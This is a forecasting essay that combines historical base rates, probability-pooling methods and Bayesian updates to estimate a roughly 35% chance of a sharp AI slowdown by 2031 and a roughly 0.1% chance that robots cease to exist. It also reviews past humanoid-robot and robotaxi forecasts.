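Humanoid shipments have beaten expectations. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 at the start of the year to 50,000 by the end of June (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months, nearly all from Chinese makers. The first forecast therefore looks much too low, and the second is within reach if the last quarter matches the third. This comparison is rough because Morgan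 Stanley counts more strictly than Counterpoint. The research firm Berg Insight was further off. It estimated 16,000 worldwide for all of 2026, according to I-Connect007, which is fewer than the lowest published count for the first six months.

Forecasters also misjudged investment in humanoid robots. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains that its forecasters had expected investment to tail off because the robots weren't useful enough. Instead it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The forecasters still think they may have been right about usefulness, but they wrongly assumed that investors would wait until the robots were useful.

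Forecasts of when robots would do useful work have been too optimistic. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla opened a small service in 2025 with an employee in each car. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year and would probably manage several thousand. A year later he said Optimus was still in development and was not doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

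Brooks has scored his own predictions since January 2018, when many readers found them gloomy. He now judges them slightly too optimistic overall. He predicted that three things would not happen before 2028: robots helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed; robots carrying parcels from a van into a house; and driverless taxis in 50 large American cities. Nobody has yet shown a robot that reliably does even one of the tasks for elderly people. Brooks has already marked all three predictions as correct.

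His record is good, but the scoring favours him. Most of these predictions give only an earliest date, so they count as correct even if the predicted event never happens. They show that he was right to doubt other people's dates, but not that he can predict when things will happen. When he did set a latest date, he was sometimes too optimistic. For example, he thought tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026.

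Brooks disputes a claim by the head of a humanoid robot company that its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. If worldwide humanoid shipments reached 50,000 in 2026 and then quadrupled every year, makers would have shipped about 17 million by the end of 2030, and over three-quarters of them would have to go to American homes. If annual shipments instead grew 38% a year, as SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches did over eight years, they would reach only about 180,000 in 2030. Brooks considers even that rate very high for a complex technology.

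Forecasts of AI test scores and of robots at work thus tend to err in opposite directions. Part of the reason is that a company can copy software but has to build every robot, as Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Data are another obstacle. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of future advances depends on a supply of high-quality training data.

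But panels with nothing to sell made most of the AI forecasts that were too low, while the missed robot targets came from companies that wanted customers and investors. Forecasts about putting AI to practical use have also been too optimistic. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ them. Forecasters may therefore be too cautious about when AI will pass a test and too optimistic about when AI or a robot will do a job. Robot forecasts are more often about doing a job, because a robot is of little use until it can do one.

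## How should the evidence be combined into a probability?

There is roughly a 35% chance that a sharp slowdown in AI will begin by the end of 2031, and roughly a 0.1% chance that robots will cease to exist by then. Both figures are judgements, and a careful forecaster could defend anything from 20% to 55% for the slowdown and from 0.01% to 1% for robot extinction. The steps below show how to reach each figure, so readers can change any assumption they disagree with and see how much the result changes.

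### Two estimates of different events

The count of past AI winters gives about a 16% chance that another begins within five years. The Lindy estimate, with the present trend dated from 2019, gives about a 42% chance (5/12) that the trend ends within five years.

Neither number is the chance of a sharp slowdown. The Lindy estimate of 42% is probably too high, because it covers any change in the trend, including speed-ups and slowdowns too mild to count. The 16% chance of a winter could be wrong in either direction. Capability can keep rising through a winter, as it did in speech recognition, and progress could halve without one, for instance if research methods stopped producing gains while investors kept funding the field.

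Combining them still gives a rough starting point. The simple average is

(16% + 42%) / 2 = 29%

The other common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 16% corresponds to odds of 0.19 and 5/12 to odds of 0.71. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(0.19 × 0.71) ≈ 0.37

Odds of 0.37 correspond to a probability of 0.37/1.37, or about 27%.

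### Which method to use

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) say in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging probabilities is correct when only one of the estimates applies and nobody knows which. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the same event at 1% and 10%. If one of them is right and you can't tell which, your estimate should be 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2%.

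The geometric mean works well for combining forecasts from people who have weighed much the same evidence. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used it for most of its estimates of disasters that could kill over a million people in a year. Six members' estimates of the chance of such a disaster from AI within ten years ranged from 1% to 40%. The geometric mean of their odds gave 9.7%, whereas a simple average would have given 17%.

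Averaging and the geometric method differ most when one estimate is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1% and 50%, which the geometric method combines to about 3%. Their average is about 25%. Researchers have not settled on one method for every purpose, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that each method is optimal by some natural measure.

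A forecaster could also multiply the odds without taking the square root, which would give 12%, less than either estimate. Tammet and colleagues show that this method is correct when the estimates come from independent evidence and both started from a prior of 50%. The winter count and the Lindy estimate meet neither condition, because both draw on the history of the same field and neither started at 50%.

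For AI, the starting date of the Lindy estimate matters far more than the choice between 27% and 29%. Dating the trend from 2012 lowers the average of the Lindy estimate and the winter rate to 21%, while dating it from April 2024 raises the average to 41%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, reports that the calibration of an average depends on how many forecasts go into it, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree. This average combines only two forecasts, and they disagree a lot.

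A starting estimate of 27% looks reasonable, if slightly low, when checked against the record of other technologies. By the random-walk calculation, progress falls short by half in about 8% of two-year periods for transistors and 21% for memory chips. Three separate two-year periods can begin between October 2026 and the end of 2031, so the chance of such a shortfall in at least one of them is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%, at the transistor rate and 51% at the memory-chip rate. Both numbers would be higher if they included slowdowns that begin partway through a period. But the Epoch index has been steadier than either technology's costs, which suggests a lower chance.

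### Why causes can't simply be added

Shortages of money, chips, power and data could each slow AI, and so could regulation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five causes had a 5% chance of producing a sharp slowdown by the end of 2031. The chance that at least one did so would depend on how they were related:

- If no two could happen together, it would be 25%, the simple sum.
- If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.
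- If they always happened together, it would be 5%.

The same five numbers could therefore give a combined probability anywhere from 5% to 25%, so the forecaster has to work out which causes would occur together.

A fall in the stock market is the most important link. It would make investors less willing to lend to AI companies, which would then order fewer chips and probably cut research too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also think it plausible that growth in computing power and research staff would slow together, because the same forces drive both.

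An invented example shows why this link matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a steep market fall. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that AI companies freeze their spending on computing and, separately, a 50% chance that they cut research deeply. Neither happens without the fall, so each has a 10% chance overall.

| | If the two cuts were independent | With the market fall behind both |
|---|---|---|
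| At least one happens | 19% | 15% |
| Both happen | 1% | 5% |

The common cause makes it less likely that at least one cut happens, but five times as likely that both happen together. The higher chance of both matters more for a sharp slowdown because, by the earlier calculations, a spending freeze alone would leave 57% of the present pace, while a freeze with slower algorithmic progress would leave 41%. A forecaster who treated the two cuts as independent would therefore underestimate the chance that the pace falls by half or more.

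Other causes make each other less likely. If companies ran short of money and stopped expanding, they would need fewer chips and less electricity, so shortages of both would be less likely.

It is also easy to confuse the chance that a cause occurs with the chance that it halves progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Most such restrictions would not halve progress over two years, because the developer could keep using the model for research and its competitors could release their own.

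*If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030*, a small play-money prediction market, is also easy to misread. Traders put "diminishing algorithmic advancements" at 81% as a possible cause, strict regulation at 72% and hardware limitations at 59%. With four less popular answers, the total is 355%. The total can exceed 100% because a slowdown can have several causes, so these numbers can't be used to work out the chance of a slowdown.

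### Updating on the state of AI spending

Neither starting estimate takes account of how fast AI companies are spending now. Bayes' rule adds this kind of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a sharp slowdown is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. The evidence is that leading developers are tripling or quadrupling their spending on computing every year, a pace they can't keep up much beyond 2028.

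Suppose we would see such overstretched spending in 75% of the futures that contain a sharp slowdown and in 50% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 75/50, or 1.5, and the new odds are

0.37 × 1.5 ≈ 0.55

which is a probability of about 36%.

The 75% is high because most ways the pace of progress could halve involve a break in the growth of computing power, and a break is more likely when companies are spending faster than they can sustain. It isn't higher because a war over Taiwan or a strict capability threshold could halve the pace even if spending were modest.

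The 50% is the more debatable number. Spending can look unsustainable for years before it stops growing, and it already looked that way to some forecasters in 2022. AI could also take over enough research to make up for slower spending. The winter rate already includes two booms that ended badly, so a much larger ratio would count some of that evidence twice.

With a ratio of 1, the probability would stay at 27%. A ratio of 2 would raise it to 42%, and a ratio of 3 to 53%.

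The geometric method has the advantage of giving the same result whether we update the estimates before or after combining them. Updating 16% and 42% separately and then combining them also gives 36%. With simple averages, updating first gives 37% and updating last gives 38%. The gap is small here, but it would grow with stronger evidence.

### The assumption that matters most

The estimate depends most on whether algorithms would keep improving if computing power grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises and falls with the growth rate of computing power. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

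The table compares this with the opposite assumption, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year whatever companies spend. Both columns start from the earlier example, in which spending triples each year and chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar.

| Yearly growth in spending | Pace if algorithms improve regardless | Pace if algorithms follow computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100% | 100% |
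| 2-fold | 84% | 72% |
| 1.5-fold | 73% | 52% |
| None | 57% | 23% |

If algorithmic progress tracks growth in computing, a sharp slowdown would only require spending growth to fall to a little under 1.5-fold a year. That would still be very fast for almost any other industry, so the slowdown could happen without a war, ban or crash.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

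Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models used the same algorithms but different amounts of computing, and their time horizons rose roughly as predicted. The rise showed signs of levelling off among the largest ones, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. Their model also rules out AI systems speeding up research without much more computing, which some of the laboratories expect to happen.

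If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a sharp slowdown by the end of 2031 is perhaps 55% likely. The chance isn't higher because spending growth could fall gradually. If it went from 3-fold to 1.8-fold and then to 1.2-fold, with two years at each rate, the pace would drop to 64% and then 36% of its present level. Neither step halves the pace, so the slowdown wouldn't meet the definition. If algorithms improve regardless of spending, the chance is perhaps 20%, mostly from a conflict over Taiwan, a strict capability threshold or research methods that stop working. Weighting the two views equally gives about 38%, close to the 36% from the Bayesian update.

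These two views set the range of 20% to 55%. It is wide, but forecasters usually make their ranges too narrow. The AI researcher Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals about the future of AI. They could have entered 0 to 100 on any question with a percentage answer, but most gave very narrow ranges, and they were overconfident on every question.

### How robots could cease to exist

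Even if production had stopped at the end of 2025, more than three million industrial robots would still be running at the end of 2031. The number of robots at work could be below 1,000 by then only if something removed or disabled millions of machines.

**A catastrophe that ends civilisation**

Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 0.85% chance that by 2030 some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.01% chance that fewer than 5,000 people would be left.

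The probability of robot extinction by this route should lie between those numbers, much nearer the lower one. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave most factories standing. Even one medium-sized industrial country that kept its power stations running would have far more than 1,000 robots.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts in the tournament gave a median 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% for superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years, 6% would be about 0.4% in any five-year period. But forecasters expect most of the danger from AI to come later in the century, so the chance for the next five years should be lower than that.

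In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, again one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. On this view, slow progress in AI makes robot extinction less likely. Even a disaster in which AI systems displaced people might not end robots, because those systems would need machines to maintain power stations and build chips.

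A severe solar storm is an unusual case because it could stop machines without killing many people directly. Samotsvety's discussion gives four estimates of the chance of a storm as large as the one in 1859 in the next decade: 0.7%, 4.1%, 6.4% and 11.3%, depending on the method. Such a storm could damage power grids, but it would cause robot extinction only if the power was still off almost everywhere on 31 December 2031.

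A worldwide ban could eliminate robots only if governments agreed on it and owners obeyed it almost without exception. Deloitte expects there to be up to 5.5 million industrial robots in 2026, and owners would have to get rid of 99.98% of them. Some illegal production of CFCs continued even under the treaty against them. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an agreement by 2029 and a 1 in 20 chance of near-perfect enforcement by the end of 2031, the combined chance would be 0.005%. Both inputs are guesses and are probably too high.

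People may stop calling some machines robots once they become ordinary, just as few people call a washing machine a robot. This would not affect the forecast, because ISO defines a robot by what it does. A replacement outside that definition would need constant human control or have to work without any mechanism, and neither kind is likely to replace robots in the world's factories within five years.

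These routes add up to well under 0.1%, and any overlap between them would make the true total smaller. Allowing for routes that nobody has thought of raises the estimate to about 0.1%. Samotsvety's forecasters made a similar allowance when they gave a 21% chance to a deadly disaster that wasn't on their list, almost as much as they gave to war.

The probability that robots cease to exist depends mostly on how severe a catastrophe it would take to end them. It is close to 0.01% if only the near-extinction of humanity would do it, and close to 1% if any disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would.

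### What if AI stopped improving completely?

Existing robots would keep working. Many factory robots still follow fixed routines, like the first generation that Edison Group's *The humanoid revolution walking your way* describes, so they don't depend on progress in AI.

Robots that use a foundation model would also keep working, because a trained model can still be used for tasks such as folding towels after researchers stop improving it. Humanoid sales would probably fall most, since many buyers are paying for what the robots may learn to do later, but humanoids are still a tiny share of all robots.

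A halt in AI would therefore slow the spread of robots into homes and hospitals without bringing their number anywhere near 1,000.

### What should change these estimates

The following results would be good reasons to revise the 35% for a sharp slowdown:

| What to watch | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score in September 2027 (166 a year earlier) | It is below 173 | It is about 180 or slightly higher |
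| Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2027 (nearly $10 billion a year earlier) | It is below $15 billion | It is above $30 billion |
| Hyperscalers' investment in 2027 (analysts expect $1.1 trillion) | It is below the 2026 total | It is well above $1.1 trillion |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 (the company expects $105 billion) | It is below $70 billion | It is above $105 billion |
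| Chip exports from Taiwan | War or a blockade stops them for three months | New factories elsewhere could replace most of them |
| American law | Most leading developers must wait at least 180 days between models | No binding limit on speed is in force by the end of 2029 |

An unusually small rise in the ECI would be much stronger evidence than a normal one. Suppose the index would rise by less than 7 points in the first year in 20% of futures with a sharp slowdown, but in only 4% of the others. The likelihood ratio for such a small rise is then 5, which would raise the estimated probability of a sharp slowdown from 35% to 73%. A rise of 7 points or more has a ratio of 0.8/0.96, or 0.83, and would lower the estimate only to 31%, because most slowdowns in the period would begin later.

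The financial signs are closely linked, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply a separate likelihood ratio for each. A market crash could reduce spending by both Anthropic and the hyperscalers, and the two declines would then be one piece of evidence. A very large rise in the ECI would also be hard to interpret, because a later return to the usual pace could count as a sharp slowdown.

For robot extinction, even another slump like that of 2009 should hardly change the estimate. Any of these developments would justify raising the 0.1% substantially:

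- Factories install fewer than 100,000 industrial robots worldwide in a year, compared with over 600,000 in 2025.
- Surveys show that owners scrapped or shut down more than 20% of working robots in a year. Under the IFR's rule, fewer than 4% left service in 2024.
- Countries with more than half of the world's industrial robots order owners to scrap working machines.
- A disaster kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

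The estimate should fall as the deadline approaches, even if nothing remarkable happens. If four million robots are still working at the end of 2029, owners would have to retire more than 98% of the remaining machines in each of the next two years to bring the total below 1,000.
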